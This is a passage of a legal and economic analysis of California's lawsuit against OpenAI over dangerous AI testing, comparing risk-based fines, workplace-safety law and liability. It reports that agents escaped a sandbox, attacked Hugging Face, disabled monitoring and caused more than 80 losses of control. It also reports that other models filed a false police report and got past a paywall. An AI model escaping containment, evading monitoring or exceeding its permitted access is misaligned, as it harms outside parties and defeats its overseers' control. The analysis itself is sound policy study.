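Weighing harm against social value may be the hardest part of the case. Bonta alleges that during experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards it puts on its public models. OpenAI could answer that a developer often has to do this to find out what a model can do, and that the public is safer if developers learn this before release. SB 1047's drafters accepted some version of this argument, since they exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the bill's main ban. Without disputing the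 value of testing, the state can argue that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a stronger sandbox with someone watching, so the test's value does not justify the danger.

### What Bonta wants the court to order

The state is mainly seeking abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Abatement is the traditional remedy for a nuisance and requires the defendant to remove the dangerous condition. In the lead paint case, that meant paying for inspections and repairs. Here it would presumably mean stronger containment and monitoring. An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law could require much the same changes, so the state could still obtain them if the nuisance theory fails.

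The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Headwaters Wire. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack were a violation, they would owe $88 million. The state could also try to count misleading statements, and those counts can grow quickly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this statute and a related one, largely by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for pelvic mesh implants.

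Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from what he calls its risky business practices, a remedy known as disgorgement. Those profits would be hard to calculate because an experimental model earns nothing while it is in a sandbox. The state might point to the money OpenAI saved by not paying for better monitoring, or to later sales of products that came out of the tests, but it would have to connect those sums to the violations.

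None of these remedies is meant to compensate Hugging Face, which can bring its own case to recover its losses.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri objected that the suit singles OpenAI out for an industry-wide problem. Pusateri also told Boone that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals.

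There is evidence that other developers have the same problem. Four days before Bonta filed his case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites news reports that one Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits also say that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and other losses of control. These too are plaintiffs' allegations, and the incidents range from trivial to alarming.

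"Everyone does it" is a weak legal defence, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, and a prosecutor doesn't have to sue every offender at once. The argument is stronger when the issue is what OpenAI could reasonably have done. If no laboratory knows how to contain agents like these, the state can't argue that OpenAI should have copied a competitor. But a judge might then ask why anyone runs such tests on machines that let agents reach the internet. The state's position would be stronger if it could show that some ordinary precaution, such as having a person read the alerts, would have stopped the attack on the first day.

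OpenAI's repairs since July may help it more, because a judge who believes the company has fixed its sandbox may see little left to abate. Bonta will probably respond by citing the October report, made more than two months after the attack, that agents had disabled monitoring.

OpenAI has so far made its case through a spokesman. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still explaining the new lawsuit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. No ruling seems to have followed, which is unsurprising because a defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond in court.

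### How much the case can settle

The most useful ruling might come early. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim by arguing that, even if every allegation is true, running a risky test is not a nuisance. The judge would then have to decide whether danger to the public is enough to make it one, before the parties argue about what happened in the sandbox. A trial judge's answer would not bind other courts, but an appeals court's would carry weight across California.

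If the state won only on its deception claim, the case would establish much less. OpenAI would owe penalties for describing its tests inaccurately, and other developers might respond by promising less. Many cases of this kind end in settlements, and a settlement might improve OpenAI's testing considerably while leaving the legal question open.

The state's nuisance claim depends on the break-in much more than its deception claim does. Suppose the agents had found the hole in the sandbox, but an engineer had closed it before any of them used it. The deception claim would be nearly as strong, because OpenAI's statements about constant oversight would have been just as inaccurate. But to prove a nuisance, Bonta would have had to persuade a judge that an uneventful test interfered substantially with the lives of people who had never heard of it, without an attack to show how easily the agents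 could get out. He might never have learned of the test, since Hugging Face would have had nothing to notice.

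## How do other safety laws punish risk without injury, and does it prevent accidents?

California's attorney general turned to nuisance law because no state statute plainly forbade OpenAI to run a dangerous test. Employers in older industries have been subject to such statutes since the United States passed its Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 and Britain passed its Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Both laws let officials punish an employer for a danger that has hurt nobody. Economists have spent decades testing whether inspections and fines under the American law reduce injuries.

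### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the American workplace safety law, mostly relies on detailed standards, such as rules on machine guards. Congress apparently realized that OSHA could not write a standard for every kind of job, so it added a catch-all "general duty clause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. The clause requires employers to remove "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring their workers, or are "likely" to.

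Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, an official OSHA letter, breaks a violation into four elements:

1. The employer's own workers were exposed to a hazard that it had failed to remove.
2. The hazard was recognized.
3. It was killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to.
4. The employer could have corrected it in a feasible and useful way.

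OSHA must also show that the employer knew or should have known of the violation, but it doesn't have to show that an accident happened. The compliance firm J. J. Keller explains that an accident may be evidence of a hazard but doesn't prove a violation. Tribunals generally interpret "likely" to mean that an accident, if it occurred, would probably cause death or serious injury. The accident itself doesn't have to be probable. That reading would suit AI, where the worst outcomes may be improbable.

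The other elements would be harder to meet. General duty violations make up a small part of OSHA's citations, partly because of this four-part test, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer could not easily deny that escaping agents are a recognized hazard. But the first developer to face a new kind of danger could argue that nobody had recognized it yet, and a developer could argue that there was no feasible fix if no known sandbox could contain its agents.

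The state might answer that the activity should stop. OSHA came close to that position with SeaWorld, which it cited after an orca killed a trainer. In 2014 a federal appeals court agreed that SeaWorld had to protect its trainers from close contact with the whales during shows. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. According to Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*, he held that the general duty clause does not let OSHA regulate hazards that arise from the normal activities of professional, athletic or entertainment occupations. OSHA has since moved towards the dissent. In July 2025 it proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *General Duty Clause to Inherently Risky Professional Activities* (2025), that would exclude from the clause inherently risky activities intrinsic to those occupations. AI developers could make a similar argument about a general duty of their own, since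 testing a model for dangerous abilities means having it attempt dangerous tasks.

### Bacteria in the cooling towers

Unlike the American clause, which protects only the employer's own workers, Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act protects everyone else. It requires an employer, so far as is reasonably practicable, to run its business so that they "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety." The High Court's *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003) explains that a breach is a crime and that, once the question is what was reasonably practicable, the accused has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

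The leading case on risk without injury involved the Science Museum in London. A minister told Parliament that the museum faced charges after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at one of its buildings. Nobody had caught the disease. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown actual risk to the public, because it had not proved that bacteria escaped into the air where passers-by could inhale them.

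The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993. Lord Justice Steyn held that "risks" has its ordinary meaning, which includes the possibility of danger. The prosecution therefore had to prove only that the bacteria might get out. He thought the museum's narrower reading would make the Act much harder to enforce and far less effective at protecting public health.

A computer worm behind a faulty barrier is much like bacteria in a cooling tower. On Steyn's reasoning, a prosecutor would not have to show that the worm escaped. Section 3 doesn't mention any particular industry, so in principle it could already apply to an AI developer that runs dangerous tests in Britain. It would cover a worm that might shut down a hospital, but not one that could only destroy data, because the section protects health and safety, not property.

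Later judges set some limits. In 2008 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction of a headmaster after a young pupil fell on some steps at playtime and later died. The risk had to be real and not "hypothetical or fanciful," according to a summary by the barristers' chambers 9SJS. The House of Lords also made cases without an injury harder to prove, as reported in SHP's *Lords’ ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008). Lord Hope said that when someone has been hurt at work, "the facts will speak for themselves." Prosecutors can still win a conviction when nobody has been hurt, but they must identify what the employer did wrong and prove it.

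### Do inspections prevent injuries?

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading. OSHA tends to inspect dangerous workplaces, so inspections can be associated with more injuries. A factory that has an unusually bad year will also tend to improve the next year, whether or not an inspector visits.

Random selection avoids both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California's high-injury industries that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had not been picked. Injuries fell by a little over 9% after an inspection, the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. A US Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers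 did not know which firms had been eligible for the random selection but not picked, so they built the comparison group by matching.

The same team later studied a much larger federal lottery covering 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. The funder's summary, Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, reports a more modest result. Workplaces that OSHA actually inspected had 4% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the estimate is right, inspections are still a cheap way to prevent injuries. Each inspection cost $3,400, so OSHA would have spent about $4,250 for every serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

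The published paper on the same programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period explains some of the difference. OSHA also later inspected about a quarter of the comparison group, which probably made the 4% figure too low. But the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 4% figure, so they had less room to choose a flattering method. The true effect may well lie between the two.

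Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces with injury rates just above and just below the cutoff that put them on OSHA's main inspection list. Inspections reduced cases involving time off, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20% in the following year, but the study found no effect after that. An earlier study by Peto and colleagues applied the same method to 2007 data alone and found no significant effect. Li and Singleton also found none when they looked only at 2007.

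### Does it take a fine?

Studies suggest that workplace inspections reduce injuries more when they lead to penalties. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005 fell by an average of 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. They found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or for any inspection of a workplace with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

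The fine itself may not have caused the improvement. Inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have more to fix than the ones that pass. An inspector who issues a fine also tells the company what is wrong and orders it to fix the problem. To isolate the fine's effect, OSHA would have to choose at random which violators to fine.

The effect of inspections with penalties has also varied a lot over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimate that these inspections reduced injuries by about 15% in the earliest years they studied, 8% in 1987–91, and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline but could not settle on one.

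The evidence that the threat of a fine reduces injuries is weaker than the evidence that actual fines do. Gray and Scholz's *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* found a 22% fall in injuries at plants that OSHA had inspected and penalized, but estimated that all of the agency's enforcement together had reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2%. A systematic review by the Institute for Work and Health, reported by Claims Journal (2015), also found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence that the general threat of inspection does.

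Large fines may have harmful effects that the California study did not detect. A working paper, *Heterogeneous Enforcement*, compares fined plants with similar unfined ones and finds that fines above $100 per worker made plants 70% more likely to close. A fine of that size would be negligible for a frontier developer with thousands of employees and billions of dollars in revenue.

### Publicity and pollution

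Penalties seem to deter violations better when they are publicized. OSHA's regional offices issue a press release when a company's penalties pass a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of penalties just above the threshold with those just below it, which were about as large but got no press release. Other workplaces within about three miles of a publicized offender went on to have 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

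But only workplaces in areas with strong unions improved. Johnson explains that employers worried about how their workers would respond. Most AI engineers don't belong to a union, though they can easily find another job, which may give them similar leverage. However, journalists already cover AI developers' mistakes closely, so an official announcement might add little to what the public knows.

Studies of environmental fines also give mixed results. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined, which had learned that their regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable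 effect.

But more inspections don't always help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with an Indian regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits the regulator's staff chose themselves, because staff had a better idea of where those polluters were.

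### From factories to AI laboratories

AI regulators would have far fewer companies to inspect than OSHA does. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them in a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state with enough expert staff could visit each one every month. It could then rely more on direct inspection, for which the evidence is fairly good, and less on the general threat of a visit.

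Enforcement depends on having staff who keep inspecting, so it can shrink without any change in the law. OSHA inspections fell by 20% between the middle of 2024 and the same months of 2025, according to internal figures quoted by a group of senators and cited in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026).

OSHA rarely uses its general duty clause, so the studies mostly measure what happens when an inspector enforces specific rules. A factory manager who learns that a saw needs a guard can buy one. Nobody has an equally reliable list of repairs for an AI laboratory, and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk doesn't supply one. The studies therefore support fining a developer that leaves a known flaw in its sandbox more strongly than fining one whose whole approach to safety seems too weak.

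Haviland and colleagues found no effect in workplaces with more than 250 employees, which is also worrying because frontier developers are much larger. Large manufacturers may already have been fairly safe, or they may have been able to ignore OSHA's fines. Only the second explanation would be a reason to set much higher penalties for AI developers.

The biggest problem is that researchers can count factory injuries but have no comparable series of AI catastrophes. Suppose there are five developers and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There would then be one about every 20 years on average. A law that halved the risk would be an enormous success, but it would only lengthen the average gap to about 40 years. Researchers would need centuries of records to distinguish that reliably from luck.

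### Refineries, reactors and a wood mill

High-hazard industries are a closer comparison, and their experience is a reason not to rely on injury rates. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that the refinery's processes were under control. Measures that prevent falls and cut fingers do not necessarily prevent explosions. An AI developer could similarly get much better at blocking rude or misleading answers while its containment of dangerous models stayed weak.

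Congress also created a general duty for chemical plants in a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act. Facilities that handle extremely hazardous substances must identify the hazards of an accidental release, take the steps needed to prevent one, and limit the damage if one occurs. Courts must apply this duty in the same way as OSHA's general duty clause, but it also protects people who live nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency can penalize a plant that has never had a release. Of the American laws described here, this one comes closest to what SB 1047 would have done for AI models.

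Researchers who study rare disasters often count smaller warning events instead. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), Jonathan Feinstein used "abnormal occurrences" at reactors, which are far more common than meltdowns. Researchers could count sandbox escapes in the same way for AI, and they could already start with OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control. But a developer facing fines would have a reason to record fewer of these events. Li and Singleton considered the same concern about injury records and found little sign of cheating, but OSHA's inspectors audit those records.

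A British case shows that a duty about risk can be useful even after a disaster. In July 2015 an explosion killed four people at Bosley Mill in Cheshire, which ground wood into fine powder. The Court of Appeal's *Wood Treatment Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) describes evidence that dust leaked from badly maintained machines and piled up around the mill. Prosecutors alleged that the mill cleaned up when regulators were due to visit and used deception to hide the condition of parts of the site. They charged the company with corporate manslaughter.

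But the explosion had destroyed much of the evidence of how it began. The experts on both sides agreed that the fuel might have come from a single sudden leak that morning and not from the old dust. The trial judge ruled that the jury could not convict the company of manslaughter, because its negligence might not have caused the deaths. The company did plead guilty to an offence under the 1974 Act. For that offence, prosecutors had to prove that the company exposed people to a risk, but not what set off the explosion. An AI system that caused a catastrophe might also destroy the records of how it happened.

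## When is it better to punish the risk than to wait for the harm?

A law that punished only proven harm might have left the company in the Bosley Mill case with no penalty. Punishing the risk itself avoids that problem, but a court then has to decide how dangerous something was when nothing went wrong. Economists have studied this choice for decades, starting from the idea that both approaches make a company equally careful under ideal conditions. They disagree about what happens when those conditions fail.

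### Why the two approaches can deter equally

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for a precaution. If it doesn't, it will cause *h* dollars of harm with probability *p*. Assume that it could pay for any harm in full, that its victims would always sue and win, and that the state would always catch it skipping the precaution. Assume also that it is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $1.

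If the company has to compensate its victims, skipping the precaution costs it *h* with probability *p*, or *p* × *h* on average. If the state instead fines the company *p* × *h* for skipping the precaution, the company pays that amount for certain. Either way, it will take the precaution whenever doing so costs less than *p* × *h*, the expected harm. These are also the precautions worth taking for society, since they cost less than the expected harm they prevent.

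*The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006) reaches the same result for risk-neutral offenders and adds that act-based sanctions punish more people, but less severely. If the probability of harm, *p*, is one in a thousand, then for every thousand careless companies, an act-based rule imposes a thousand modest fines, while a harm-based rule typically makes one unlucky company pay an enormous sum.

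Real companies don't meet all of these conditions. Obidzinski (2016), in *Act-Based Sanctions*, writes that the equivalence no longer holds if offenders have limited assets, dislike risk or can invest in avoidance, or if punishment is costly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between lawsuits and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The case for acting before harm is stronger if the company couldn't pay or might escape a lawsuit. Running costs usually favour waiting, while knowledge of the risk can favour either approach.

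### A developer that could not pay

Suppose a developer could remove a 0.1% chance of an accident causing $100 billion of harm by spending $50 million on better containment for a new model. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs.

But the developer has only $20 billion in assets. If the accident happens, it will lose the $20 billion and go bankrupt, and other people will bear the remaining $80 billion of harm. Its expected liability is therefore 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million, so it saves money by skipping the precaution.

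Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) applies the term to anyone who can't pay the full amount they owe, even if they have some money. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, partly because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

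Now suppose the state can fine the developer for skipping the precaution and has a 25% chance of finding out. A fine of $400 million makes the expected sanction $100 million, equal to the expected harm. The developer could pay the fine with 2% of its assets, and it is better off buying the precaution.

| Sanction for skipping the $50 million precaution | Developer would pay | Chance of paying | Expected cost |
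|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, if it could pay in full | $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Liability, with $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | 0.1% | $20 million |
| Fine for creating the risk | $400 million | 25% | $100 million |

A fine of just over $200 million would be enough to change this decision. The larger fine would also lead the developer to buy containment costing $90 million, which is still less than the harm it would prevent. Liability alone would work only if the developer had at least $50 billion, because 0.1% of that is $50 million, the price of the precaution.

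A developer cannot pay more than it owns, whether in damages or in fines. Its expected liability is therefore at most its assets multiplied by the chance of an accident, which here is $20 million. Its expected fine is at most its assets multiplied by the chance of detection, which here is $5 billion. So a fine can deter a judgment-proof developer more strongly than liability whenever a violation is more likely to be detected than to cause an accident. That is usually true of rare catastrophes, but it is less likely to be true of conduct so reckless that an accident will probably follow. A statute that sets a low maximum penalty also removes most of the fine's advantage.

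The developer may also escape a lawsuit. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives two examples, harms that are hard to trace to their source and harms spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. If investigators had only an even chance of tracing the accident to this developer's model, the developer's expected liability would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Doubling the damages would not help, since the developer couldn't pay them.

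Whether a developer could pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the accident and of the company. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars and could probably pay for a $100 billion accident. Many large developers could survive a bill for $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in SB 53. A company's market value may overstate what victims could collect, because much of it depends on expected profits that a catastrophe might wipe out. But shareholders would lose that value, which gives them some reason to be careful even if victims never receive it.

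### Can liability be repaired?

Whether it is better to punish the risk than to wait for the harm depends heavily on which liability rule applies. Strict liability, unlike negligence, makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Shavell shows that limited assets weaken a company's incentive to be careful less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company avoids negligence liability entirely.

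To see why, suppose that the $50 million containment would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would still prevent $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the containment would save the developer with $20 billion in assets only $20 million, by reducing its expected liability from $60 million to $40 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, the developer would buy the containment because doing so would reduce its expected liability from $60 million to nothing.

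This counts in favour of existing law, since AI developers mostly face a negligence rule. But the effect depends on how much risk remains after the precaution. In the original example, containment removed all the risk, so negligence did no better than strict liability. The effect also requires the court to recognize that reasonable care included the containment.

A legislature could instead require developers to insure themselves. Few would buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to their victims. For the original $100 billion risk, that share would be $80 million of a fair premium of $100 million. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check the containment, the developer would save $100 million in premiums by spending $50 million on safety. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same with or without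 that spending, and the developer would have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance could then make things worse. Insurers would also probably not sell $100 billion of cover for a risk with no history of claims.

The state could also require developers to hold enough assets to pay for a catastrophe, but this would exclude smaller companies that were willing to pay for all the expected harm they caused. Or it could make parent companies and major shareholders liable, which helps if they have money and some control over the developer.

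Fines for unreasonable risk also leave a gap, because developers don't pay for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. In the second example, a developer that buys the containment still exposes the public to a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion accident, or $200 million in expected harm. If running the model with that containment counts as reasonable, the developer pays no fine, so it may build and run more dangerous models than it would if it had to pay for the remaining risk. Strict liability would make it pay for part of that risk.

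### What a court would have to know

Liability can work even if the state doesn't know how large the risk is. Shavell uses the example of an exposed live wire. The state may have no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, but it can still make the owner pay if someone does. The owner probably has a better idea of who walks past and can decide whether to cover the wire. To set an accurate fine for leaving the wire exposed, the state would have to estimate the chance that someone will step on it.

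A court could easily get this estimate wrong for an AI model. If the true chance of the $100 billion accident were 0.01%, the expected harm would be only $10 million, and a $50 million precaution would be a waste. A court that thought the chance was 0.1% would put the expected harm at $100 million and push the developer into buying the precaution.

Limited assets don't distort every decision, either. The containment is worth buying if it removes a risk of more than 0.05%. The developer with $20 billion will buy it without the threat of a fine if it removes a risk of more than 0.25%. The fine improves the developer's decision only between those two figures, and a court may have no reliable way to tell 0.04% from 0.1%. The range is wider for larger catastrophes, starting at 0.005% if the accident would cause $1 trillion of harm.

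But only strict liability lets a court avoid judging the risk. In a negligence case, the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is close to the question it would face in a case about risk alone. Negligence works better than strict liability when a developer has too few assets to pay for the harm, but it gives up much of the advantage of liability, which is that the court doesn't need to know how large the risk was. The accident helps the court by showing what went wrong, but it may also make the danger look more obvious than it was beforehand.

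Developers also do not always know more than the state. Garoupa and Obidzinski argue that when people disagree about the chance of harm, the choice of sanction depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed. Liability influences a developer through the developer's own estimate of the risk. If its managers think the chance of the accident is 0.001%, they will put their expected liability at $200,000, even if that estimate of the chance is badly wrong. In an extension of his model, Shavell finds that regulation is better than liability when companies greatly underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

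Shavell concludes that combining regulation with liability is often best. The state sets a minimum level of care, and liability encourages the more dangerous companies to do more. In his numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When they had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best combination required each to spend $70 on care, less than the $86 that would be best without liability. When they had $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best policy was to require $86, and liability added nothing.

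An AI developer with $20 billion in assets that could cause a $100 billion accident has weaker incentives to take precautions than any company in that last case. The model therefore suggests relying mainly on regulation for accidents of that size and giving liability a larger role in smaller ones. However, it assumes that the regulator knows at least the average danger and how much each precaution reduces it, and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

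### Mistakes and running costs

A fine also deters less if courts sometimes impose it on careful companies. In the original example, a developer that skips the containment can expect to pay $100 million in fines on average. A developer that buys it pays $50 million, plus any fines imposed by mistake. If courts wrongly fined careful developers 5% of the time, buying the containment would cost an average of $70 million in total, and the developer would still buy it. If they did so more than 12.5% of the time, buying it would cost more than skipping it.

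Schwartzstein and Shleifer study what happens when both courts and regulators make mistakes about which precautions are worthwhile. They find that regulation can still improve matters, depending partly on how competent each institution is. In some cases it may even be efficient to let a regulator's decision block later lawsuits, which could help if fear of a mistaken judgment would otherwise discourage valuable activity.

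Liability for harm gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk after the dangerous act. For example, a developer that has released a risky model can still watch for misuse and repair its filters to avoid paying damages. A one-time fine for the release does not create this incentive, so a state would need to add daily penalties or a court order to get the same effect. Fines for risk also encourage secrecy, because a company can hide a careless test more easily than a catastrophe.

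Waiting is usually cheaper for the state because most dangerous conduct causes no harm. Shavell suggests that courts might face at least a thousand times as many cases if they tried to punish all the careless acts that now go unpunished, such as bad driving and failing to clear icy pavements. That objection is much weaker for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers. If each case cost $10 million to investigate and try, and the state detected 25% of violations, it would spend an average of $2.5 million per violation, while the containment in the example is worth $50 million more than it costs. If the fine deterred most violations, the state would also rarely have to bring a case.

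### Anthropic's case for waiting

Many of these arguments came up in the debate over California's SB 1047. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. One of the main changes was to replace most pre-harm enforcement with liability for an actual catastrophe, which the company called "deterrence". That label is a little misleading, because fines imposed before any harm also deter.

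At that stage, the bill required developers' safety protocols to meet certain standards, such as including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers also had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could sue for large penalties if a protocol fell short.

Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry but not one still doing original research to work out best practice. Its leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, which was the first of its kind and less than a year old. They still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might do worse, and that there was a substantial risk the agency would "simply be wrong" about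 what prevents catastrophes. Companies would then spend money on useless measures, and the law might lock the industry into bad practices.

The letter argued that liability would use what developers know and let them change their methods as they learned more. Liability would also appeal to honest sceptics about catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril."

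The company did want legislators to change the law. It conceded that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted developers to share liability if their protocols fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Even the best-known argument for waiting allowed some enforcement before harm. One passage limits this enforcement to making sure that companies publish their protocols and are honest about following them. The detailed list of amendments goes further and would let the state act against a company for failing to develop, publish or implement a protocol, making materially false statements about it, or creating "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety."

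### How well does that case hold up?

The letter defines a catastrophe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, but it does not discuss what happens when a developer can't pay. Its proposal could work well for a $1 billion accident, which a large developer could pay for, but if the accident would cause $100 billion in damage, the sceptical developer in the example would mostly be putting other people at risk.

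Liability for harm has the least influence on developers who think a catastrophe is almost impossible. This spares them a useless expense if they are right, but if they are wrong, they are the companies that most need outside pressure to take precautions. The letter presents developers' freedom to act on their own risk estimates as an advantage, but it is one only if those estimates are better than the state's.

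The knowledge problem remains after a catastrophe. A court applying Anthropic's proposal would have to compare the developer's protocol with "best practices or relevant standards," which Anthropic had just said were mostly unknown. Anthropic expected better practices to emerge as companies experimented, and a court judging an accident years later might well know more. But developers would have to guess now how that court will judge them, and they dislike a vague duty enforced before harm for the same reason.

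The case for fines is stronger when an accident might be too large for the industry to learn from in the usual way, as some AI accidents might be. Irreversibility does not by itself favour fines, because a solvent company would be careful if it were liable for the very high value that economists can put on lost lives. The letter called for "iteration and experimentation," and developers can do much of that with tests and near misses. But liability gives them little reason to treat a near miss as a warning if they expect never to pay for an actual accident. The exception for imminent catastrophic risk helps only partly, because by the time a danger is imminent it may be too late to redesign the model.

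The argument that nobody knew the right precautions was probably strongest in 2024. Anthropic (2024) suggested in an August letter to Governor Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years." By August 2026, the start of that range, developers had much more experience with safety frameworks, and after the Hugging Face attack none could plausibly call escaping agents an unknown danger.

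But OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control suggest that reliable containment is still difficult, and developers can know that a danger exists without knowing how to remove it. The growth in knowledge therefore supports fining developers for leaving out well-understood precautions, such as having someone read the alerts, much more than it supports detailed rules about how to make a powerful model safe.

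A general duty of reasonable care also addresses part of the letter's complaint. Because it doesn't specify which measures developers must use, a regulator can't lock the industry into the wrong ones in advance. But it creates uncertainty, because a developer that makes a defensible choice may still have to persuade a judge who would have chosen differently.

### Where Anthropic and others have moved

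Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 after the August amendments narrowed the penalties available before harm. It told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It still objected that the attorney general could seek injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach." It also worried that state requirements for auditors might bring back some of the enforcement that the legislature had removed.

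In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. Anthropic also supported fines for developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks. New York and Illinois took the same approach, and the penalties in all three states' laws closely resemble those the July 2024 letter proposed. But none of these laws adopts the letter's other main proposal, that courts consider the quality of a developer's framework when deciding who should pay for a catastrophe. Their penalty clauses also don't cover imminent catastrophic risk. The three legislatures accepted Anthropic's argument for less enforcement before harm without adding the liability that was supposed to replace it.

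By October 2026 Anthropic was offering Congress a draft bill that would let the federal government block an AI model before it hurt anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

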